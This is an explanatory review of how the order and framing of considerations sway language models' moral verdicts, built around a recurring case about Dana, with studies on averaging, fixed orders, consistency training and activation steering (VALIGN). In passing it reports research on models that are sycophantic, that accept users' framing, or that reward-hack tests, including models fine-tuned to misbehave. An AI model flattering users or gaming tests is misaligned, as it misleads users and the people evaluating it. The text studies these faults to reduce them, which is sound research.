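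Putting everything in one message also takes only one call to the model. Tennant and colleagues found no clear average order effect in that format, but real users tend to add information after the first reply. A system could then combine everything the user has said into a new message and send it to the model without the model's earlier answers. This proposal is reasonable, but Tennant and colleagues didn't test it.

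Individual verdicts can still flip inside a single message, and changing the format also has effects. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, scores on one question about responsibility were 0.39 points lower on average when each question was asked in a separate conversation, and no model's scores moved in the same direction on every question. A combined message may also lose something the user meant to convey. If Dana wrote "forget the appointment, she's found a lift", the system must delete the old consideration instead of listing both.

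A stronger safeguard is to show the model one consideration per call and have software add up the ratings, so that no consideration can influence another through its position. Asking for all the ratings in one prompt can still produce order effects. When Xu and colleagues had models score a text on four or six criteria at once, the order of the criteria affected the scores in 58 of 60 tests, and one average score differed by 0.80 points on a five-point scale between its best and worst positions.

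A rating scale can reintroduce order effects. On one set of summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the score listed last 31% of the time and the score listed first 12% of the time. The researchers had rotated the scores so that an unbiased model would have chosen each position 20% of the time. A system would therefore also need to vary the order of the scores, which multiplies the number of calls.

Adding up the ratings is the weakest part of this procedure. Samanta and colleagues rate the importance of each aspect of a moral case from 1, for an incidental detail, to 5, for something that could decide the verdict alone. Suppose the promise and the appointment both get a 4. If Dana's friend instead describes the appointment as three considerations (the missed scan, the long wait for another, and the worry in the meantime) and each gets a 3, the appointment totals 9 against the promise's 4. Addition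 also lets two ratings of 3 outweigh a 5, even though a 5 is supposed to be able to decide the verdict alone.

A model also can't properly rate a fact on its own if the fact's only effect is to weaken another reason, like the news that Dana's brother has found other helpers. Separate rating suits cases in which the reasons are independent. A final call that shows the model all the ratings together would reintroduce the risk of order effects.

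### What reordering cannot repair

Suppose Dana's brother mentions only the promise, the keys and his help last year. The biased model from the earlier table gives the drive a probability of between 19% and 21% in all six orders. The average favours him, and the withholding rule isn't triggered because the orders agree. A user who sees the same verdict in every order might trust it more, although the model was never told about the friend's appointment. Only new information can fix this, such as the friend's own account if someone asks her for it.

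A preference for affirmative verdicts remains after averaging the two orders, but for a different reason. Let t be the model's stance, p the pull of position and v the pull towards affirming whatever the question proposes. The answer reflects t + p + v in one order and t − p + v in the reverse order, so the average is t + v. Position cancels because its sign changes, but v remains because the question proposes the same action both times. Huang measured this verdict attachment with neutral labels, and it is why Huang calls balancing "necessary but not sufficient".

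Adding more models doesn't necessarily help either. *CARE* (2026), which studies how to combine scores from several models, warns that their biases can compound in ways that fixing each model separately doesn't address.

### Choosing one order on purpose

A more ambitious proposal is to use the same order in every case and defend that choice. The order might put facts before arguments, or end with the strongest objection to the proposed action.

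The main argument for a fixed rule is that the material has to come in some order. Without a rule, whoever writes the prompt chooses the order, and may have an interest in the result. Anyone can read a published rule, test it and complain about it. A fixed rule also treats similar cases alike, unlike a random draw, and needs only one model call. Some orders may be easier to follow, since a reader who knows what happened and when can probably make better sense of the arguments about it.

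Ending with an objection could also keep a model from simply defending its first impression. *OMIT the Action* (2026) includes a prompt for moral dilemmas in which the model gives a tentative yes or no, writes one sentence with the strongest case for the opposite answer, and then gives its final answer. The objection is to whichever answer the model gave first, so the prompt doesn't consistently favour "yes" or "no".

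It could still leave an order effect in place. If the appointment comes last in Dana's case, a model with a recency bias might first favour the drive, then write an objection about the promise and switch to her brother. If the promise comes last, the same model might start with her brother and switch to the drive. The verdict would depend on the order, but in the opposite direction. An experimenter would need to run this prompt on both orders of each case to see whether that happens.

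One argument against a fixed order is that it favours one side, by an amount that depends on the model. *BayesJudge* (2026) had models compare summaries in both orders. When position affected Claude Haiku 4.5's choice, the model picked whichever summary came second in 794 comparisons and whichever came first in one. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, the figures were 68 and 38. A rule that gives one side the last word could therefore be almost harmless with one model and give that side a large advantage with another. The advantage could also grow or switch sides when the developer updates the model, even though the published rule stays the same.

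Labels such as "objection" and "fact" are also easy to manipulate. If objections come last, the promise goes last when the question is whether Dana should drive her friend, and the appointment goes last when the question is whether she should help her brother. Whoever words the question therefore decides which side gets the final position. Putting facts before arguments has a similar weakness, because "Dana gave her word" is both. An adversary who knows the rule can present each point as whichever type gets the better position.

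Finally, the rule shifts the power to influence verdicts from the user to the designer. In the illustration with 100 cases, always putting the objection last would produce 43 favourable verdicts instead of the 50 expected from a random order. A designer might want that caution, for instance before an irreversible action, but could get it more openly by averaging the action's score over several orders and having the system recommend the action only if the average passes a stricter threshold, say 60% instead of 50%. People can then debate the threshold directly, and its effect doesn't depend on the model's undocumented sensitivity to order.

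A fixed order is hard to justify as a way of influencing the verdict, but clarity is a better reason to use one. For example, a system could always begin with a dated list of agreed facts, then shuffle or balance the considerations that follow. The facts would need the same scrutiny as the arguments, because a one-sided list would affect every version.

### What courts do

Courts fix the order in which the parties speak, but countries differ on which party gets the last word, and each order is considered fair where it is used. In US federal criminal trials, the prosecution gives the first closing argument, the defence answers, and the prosecution may reply. In England and Wales, the defence normally speaks after the prosecution, and the judge then sums up for the jury.

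Evidence from psychology doesn't settle whether going first or last is an advantage. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (2025) reviews experiments that varied the order of evidence within a case. Most found that later evidence had more influence (recency), but some found that earlier evidence did (primacy), and one found both. Other experiments found that evidence was more persuasive in chronological or story order than in random order. This gives some support for putting facts in sequence, but a more persuasive presentation isn't necessarily more accurate. The paper also reviews research on anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to influence a later estimate. The sentence a prosecutor requests is consistently associated with the sentence the court imposes, so an early figure may matter even if the other side speaks later.

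The paper's own five studies, with 1,023 participants, changed the order of whole cases. Participants decided two similar life-or-death cases, one that people usually approve of and one that they usually don't. In the first study, 199 people ruled on two hospital applications that were the same except for the patient's illness. Across the studies, judgments of one case in each pair were stable, while judgments of the other depended on which case came first. Some of the unstable judgments moved away from the preceding decision instead of towards it, which a simple wish to be consistent can't explain. The effect didn't appear in versions designed to draw attention to the facts thought to cause it.

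Nearly all the participants were laypeople, so the results may apply more to juries than to judges. The paper's wider concern is that when the order in which cases happen to arrive affects a ruling, precedent can carry that effect into later rulings. An AI system that decides a series of complaints in one conversation could have a similar problem. Starting a new conversation for each case prevents earlier cases from influencing later ones, as long as the system doesn't remember its past decisions.

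Courts are a weaker precedent for a fixed order than they seem. Both parties in a court case know the order in advance, have lawyers who can prepare for it, and can answer the other side. An appeal court can also review the result. A person affected by a model's verdict may not know that the model has received a prompt about them. The opportunity to reply is more worth copying from courts than any particular sequence of speakers.

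### Who should set the order

The people with the most to gain from a verdict shouldn't choose the order of presentation that leads to it. For a consumer chatbot, the model's developer could make a balanced or random order the default, since the developer usually has no stake in how Dana spends her Saturday. A business that uses the model to handle complaints against itself does have a stake, so an outside auditor should approve any departure from the default. Users should be able to ask for the opposite order, which would also help someone like Dana see how close her case is.

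Some disclosures would help anyone check the system:

- the rule for ordering considerations, and who chose it
- the model version on which someone last tested it
- how often verdicts changed when the order did, compared with reruns of an identical prompt
- for each verdict, how many orders the system tried and how many agreed
- what happens when the system withholds a verdict

Publishing a random procedure for choosing the order is much safer than publishing a fixed order, which an adversary could exploit. The adversary would know how the system draws an order but not which one it will draw. The system can record each draw and release it after the verdict, so that an auditor can repeat the run and check that nobody chose the order by hand.

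## Whether reasoning and training make models steadier

Shuffling the considerations or averaging over several orders leaves the model itself just as sensitive to order. A steadier model would need fewer such safeguards. Developers could try to make a model steadier by having it reason for longer, training it, or altering its internal activity as it runs.

In the other experiments, longer reasoning changed the effects but did not reliably remove them. It reduced some of the biases that Huang measured and barely changed others. It made little difference to how consistently models judged the Reddit posts that van Nuenen and Sachdeva used. In Blandfort and colleagues' study, it made worked examples more influential but weakened other cues.

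### Rewarding good arguments

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained Gemma-4 4B, a small open model, to argue well about moral dilemmas, hoping that this would also make it judge better. A larger Gemma model extracted 185 dilemmas from four classic novels, including *Les Misérables*, and wrote the two duties in each as logical statements. A logic solver then checked that a person could fulfil either duty but not both, and 156 passed. Dana's case would fail this check if she had time to do the drive before the move, because she could then do both. Without the check, the model could earn its reward on such a case with an easy compromise.

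For each dilemma, the model wrote eight answers from an assigned ethical viewpoint, such as utilitarianism. The same model then acted as the judge. It compared all 28 pairs of answers in both orders and picked the better argument each time. If its choice changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. The researchers converted these results into a strength s for each answer, using this formula for the chance that answer i beats answer j:

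P(i beats j) = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(sᵢ) + ν e^(sⱼ))

The parameter ν is greater than 1, which allows ties. If ν were 1.5, two equally strong answers would each win 40% of the time and tie 20% of the time. Training made the model more likely to write answers whose scores, after a penalty for length, were above the average of the other seven. The model received no information about which verdict was right and no direct reward for keeping its verdict when the options in a dilemma were swapped.

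The table compares the model before and after training. The last column shows the untrained model's results when its prompt included four worked examples that the researchers had chosen to suit each test.

| Measure | Untrained | Trained | Untrained, with four chosen examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict flips when the options are reversed | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Sides with the narrator, whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
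| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | no comparable figure |

The flip rates come from 680 deliberately ambiguous dilemmas. The second and third rows come from posts by people asking for advice. A model shows moral sycophancy if it tells Dana she did nothing wrong when she describes the dispute, and tells her brother he did nothing wrong when he describes it. It accepts the user's framing if, for example, her brother asks how to deal with a sister who breaks her word, and the model gives him tips without questioning whether that description is fair.

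Training halved the flips but barely changed sycophancy, and the other two measures got worse. The trained model also used "must" and "should" more, gave fewer reasons with "because", and hedged in 6.2% of its advice, down from 25.5%. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts learns to reach one from the easiest premise available, which is the one the user supplied. In the trained model, each additional 100 words of reasoning was associated with 48% higher odds of accepting the user's framing, though harder posts might lead to both longer reasoning and more acceptance.

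The rise in framing acceptance is small and is based on the trained and untrained models' scoring of their own answers. When the larger Gemma model rescored the same answers, it also found a rise, but with different figures (54.3% to 58.6%). The two sets of scores clearly rest on different standards for what counts as accepting a framing, so the direction of the change is more credible than its size. Some of the fall in flips may be reduced noise, because a more decisive model varies less between runs. Two variants of the training produced similar flip rates, but the researchers ran each version only once and on one size of model.

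The model wasn't as steady when it judged arguments written by people. Swapping the order of two arguments changed its choice in 29.9% of pairs before training and 38.5% afterwards.

### What four examples achieved

The 2.1% flip rate in the last column means that the untrained model could already give the same verdict in both orders and needed only a few examples to do so. The examples didn't need to be well chosen, since four arbitrary ones lowered the flip rate to 4.3%.

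Both prompts had drawbacks. Among 587 dilemmas with an answer that most people would accept, the untrained model called five irresolvable. It called 32 irresolvable with the chosen examples and 103 with the arbitrary ones. On the advice posts, the chosen examples reduced sycophancy but made the model accept the user's framing far more often. The researchers used different examples for the dilemmas and the posts, so no single prompt produced every figure in that column. Still, anyone choosing among the three versions by flip rate alone would have picked the one that accepted the user's framing most often.

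### Building frames that keep the facts

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, tried to reduce framing effects by changing a model's internal activity. They first collected 24,070 decisions between two options, covering moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between people's roles. Language models then rewrote them in three ways:

- A value frame tells the story so that a value such as security or tradition seems central, without naming it.
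- A time frame describes one option's consequences as immediate and the other's as distant.
- A vivid frame turns an option into a scene, so that "censor the post" becomes "hit censor, stopping it from spreading".

Each rewrite favoured the option the model had not originally chosen. Another model checked that the rewrite kept the facts and didn't openly recommend anything. The researchers also paraphrased the cases without slant, to see how often new wording alone changed the answer. The table gives the flip rate for each frame, with the rate for plain paraphrases in brackets.

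| Frame | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 39.9% (18.0%) | 36.3% (21.4%) | 47.2% (21.5%) |
| Time | 30.2% (23.3%) | 23.0% (15.9%) | 37.9% (19.8%) |
| Vivid | 17.4% (18.5%) | 8.6% (11.3%) | 14.0% (14.0%) |

These are small models from 2024. Vivid wording changed no more answers than a plain paraphrase did. Value frames had a clear effect, and it was just as clear in the moral dilemmas alone, where they flipped 33 to 43% of answers, compared with 12 to 14% for paraphrases.

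The time frames are harder to interpret because some of them changed the facts. One published example, which the checking model gave full marks, changed money for "the immediate needs of the community" to money for its "enduring needs". Time frames flipped 78.8% of Llama's answers on triage cases, where how soon a patient will deteriorate is a medical fact, but only 11.5% on the moral dilemmas, fewer than the paraphrases did. Much of the average effect of time frames may therefore be a reasonable response to apparent urgency.

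### Where the frames appear inside the model

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer updates a long list of numbers called the hidden state, and the model uses the final hidden state to score every possible next word. Hwang and colleagues applied the same scoring step to hidden states from earlier layers, a technique called the logit lens, to see how the preference between the two options developed.

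Cases in which the frame flipped the answer looked almost the same as cases in which it didn't in the early and middle layers. The two separated sharply in the last few layers, although value frames began to have an effect somewhat earlier. Time frames also raised the scores of words such as "immediate" and "instantly", while value frames raised only fragments with no obvious meaning.

Some of the late separation is built into the comparison, because a flip means that the other option scores higher in the final layer. The urgency words are more informative because they suggest that the model was representing the time frame when it decided, although they don't prove that this representation caused the flip.

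### Removing the frame

The researchers' method, VALIGN, tries to replace the influence of the frame with the model's own values. It has three stages:

1. Ask the model which values it bases its decisions on, and record its hidden state about two-thirds of the way through the layers. After some cleaning, this gives a "value direction", ŵ.
2. Record how the hidden state at that layer changes when the same cases become more vivid or their consequences seem nearer or further away. A statistical method finds the four directions, v̂₁ to v̂₄, that account for most of the change.
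3. When the model reads a new case, tell it to step back from urgency and vividness and rely on its core values. At the chosen layer, add the value direction to the hidden state h and remove the four framing directions.

The last stage amounts to two formulas, in which α sets the strength of the push towards the model's values:

h* = h + αŵ

h′ = h* − Σ (h* · v̂ᵢ) v̂ᵢ

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, and the first changed with the time frame. A neutral version of Dana's case gives (1, 2) and an urgent-sounding version gives (3, 2). If αŵ is (0, 0.5), the first formula gives (1, 2.5) and (3, 2.5). Removing the framing direction sets the first number to zero, so both versions become (0, 2.5) and the model continues from the same state either way.

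Across all frames, VALIGN reduced flips from 28.6% to 13.2% in Llama, from 32.3% to 21.1% in Qwen and from 21.9% to 18.2% in Mistral. A general instruction in the system prompt to rely on values achieved much of this reduction without editing the hidden state, lowering the rates to 20.8% in Llama, 22.0% in Qwen and 21.0% in Mistral. For Qwen, that was nearly the whole improvement. Llama's 13.2% is also lower than the rate at which plain paraphrases had changed its answers, so VALIGN probably made that model steadier in general, as well as less sensitive to frames.

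Asking for a short explanation before the answer raised Qwen's flip rate to 58.3%. An instruction to judge objectively raised the rate to between 50% and 54% in all three models. Answers chosen by coin toss would flip half the time, so these prompts may have disrupted the answers altogether. Hwang and colleagues note that such prompts often shifted the models' answers to the unframed cases too. The result is therefore weak evidence that reasoning increases framing effects, especially since the explanations were limited to about 100 words.

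### Why consistency is not correctness

A model that always tells people to keep their promises has a flip rate of zero. It gives the same verdict about Dana whatever the order or wording, and would do so even if her friend would die without the lift.

When a case has two possible verdicts and one of them is right, a flip means that exactly one of the model's two answers is wrong. If f is the flip rate and w is the share of cases in which both answers are wrong, then:

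error rate = f/2 + w

If a model flips in 20% of cases, at least 10% of its answers are wrong, because the two answers in a flipped case can't both be right. A model that never flips can still have any error rate, since it may be wrong both times. Suppose a model flips in 20 of 100 cases, is right both times in 70 and is wrong both times in 10. Its error rate is 20%. Training that removes all the flips could lower that rate to 10%, if the model settles on the right verdict in all 20 unstable cases, or raise it to 30%, if it settles on the wrong verdict in all of them.

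On the triage cases, which have reference answers, VALIGN raised accuracy in all three models by 0.2 to 8.2 percentage points compared with the same framed cases without it. On the role conflicts, it raised Qwen's accuracy by up to 16.5 points but lowered Llama's by 4.9 to 14.3. Mistral's accuracy on value-framed role conflicts fell by 18.8 points, to 42.1%. The researchers suggest that the values VALIGN reinforces may conflict with the obligations the model must rank.

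Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, looked for the same problem in 108 models fine-tuned to misbehave. They tried seven methods of making a model's answers more consistent, for example across different answer formats. The methods usually reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in a test to get a high score. But they usually increased sycophancy, which fell in only 12 to 42% of runs, depending on the method.

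Africa and Mani attribute this to how stable each behaviour was initially. Pressure to be consistent tends to remove intermittent behaviour and may strengthen behaviour that a model shows reliably. They also found that retraining a model on its own answers, without selecting the consistent ones, accounted for much of the reduction in bad behaviour. Their sycophantic models had learned to confirm users' wrong arithmetic, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen to an ordinary model's moral verdicts. But a model that reliably sides with whoever is telling the story has the kind of stable fault that training for consistency could reinforce.

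### Training a model to ignore too much

Consistency training can also target a particular influence. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan et al., 2025) describes training a model to respond to a prompt with an irrelevant cue as it would without the cue, and reports that this reduces sycophancy. The trainer must choose cues that are irrelevant, and the model must learn to ignore only those. A model trained to disregard what Dana's brother thinks she should do might also learn to disregard his news that he has found two other helpers.

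VALIGN carries a similar risk. In the two-number example, a real emergency could raise the first number from 1 to 3, just as urgent wording did, and the method would erase both changes.

*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) tested four kinds of consistency training on two older small models. The models answered multiple-choice questions, some with a hint such as "I believe the answer is B". On questions that a model got wrong without help, the researchers compared hints naming the right answer with hints naming a different wrong answer. Before training, the models followed each kind of hint more than half the time. Training made both kinds less effective by nearly the same amount. When the researchers adjusted one of the methods to account for whether the hint was right, it mostly worked less well.

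This doesn't prove that such training makes models ignore facts. A bare hint contains no evidence, so a model that doesn't know the answer has little basis for telling good hints from bad ones, whereas news about the two helpers gives the model a reason it can assess. But Gupta and colleagues cite earlier work in which training a model only to resist persuasion made it worse at accepting useful persuasion.

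A paired test would show whether a steadier model has also become less responsive to reasons. It would make two kinds of edits to the same cases, some that preserve the dilemma and others that add something to it. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* draws this distinction.

| Change to Dana's case | What the verdict should do |
|---|---|
| The promise and the appointment trade places | Stay the same |
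| "Lets her brother down" replaces "changes her plans" | Stay the same |
| Her brother has found two other helpers | Move towards the drive |
| The hospital has moved the appointment to Monday | Move towards helping her brother |

The researchers would run every version before and after training, and rerun identical prompts to measure how much the answers vary by chance. Tennant and colleagues have already used much of this design. They varied the order of considerations in their conversations and added both relevant facts and small talk, but they did not compare the same model before and after an attempt to make it steadier.

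Gupta and colleagues call a fix selective if it reduces the harmful influence by at least five percentage points and the helpful influence by no more than half that amount. The same test would work well for order effects. Suppose that, before training, swapping the considerations changes 20 verdicts in 100 and a decisive new fact changes 60. If the figures after training are 8 and 57, the model passes, because the order effect fell by 12 points and the response to new facts by only three. If they are 8 and 30, it fails, even though the order effect fell by the same amount. For the model that always says to keep the promise, both figures would be zero, because neither change would alter its verdicts.

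The new facts need to be strong enough that people agree which side they support, and they should support each side equally often. Otherwise a model that had come to favour one action would look responsive to the facts. A scale from "definitely not" to "definitely" would also show shifts too small to change a verdict.

The position of the edits also matters. Gupta and colleagues put every hint before the question during training. When they moved the hints to the end of the prompt, two of the four methods removed less than a tenth of the harmful influence. A paired test should therefore include positions and wordings that the training never used, since a user trying to steer the model could choose them.
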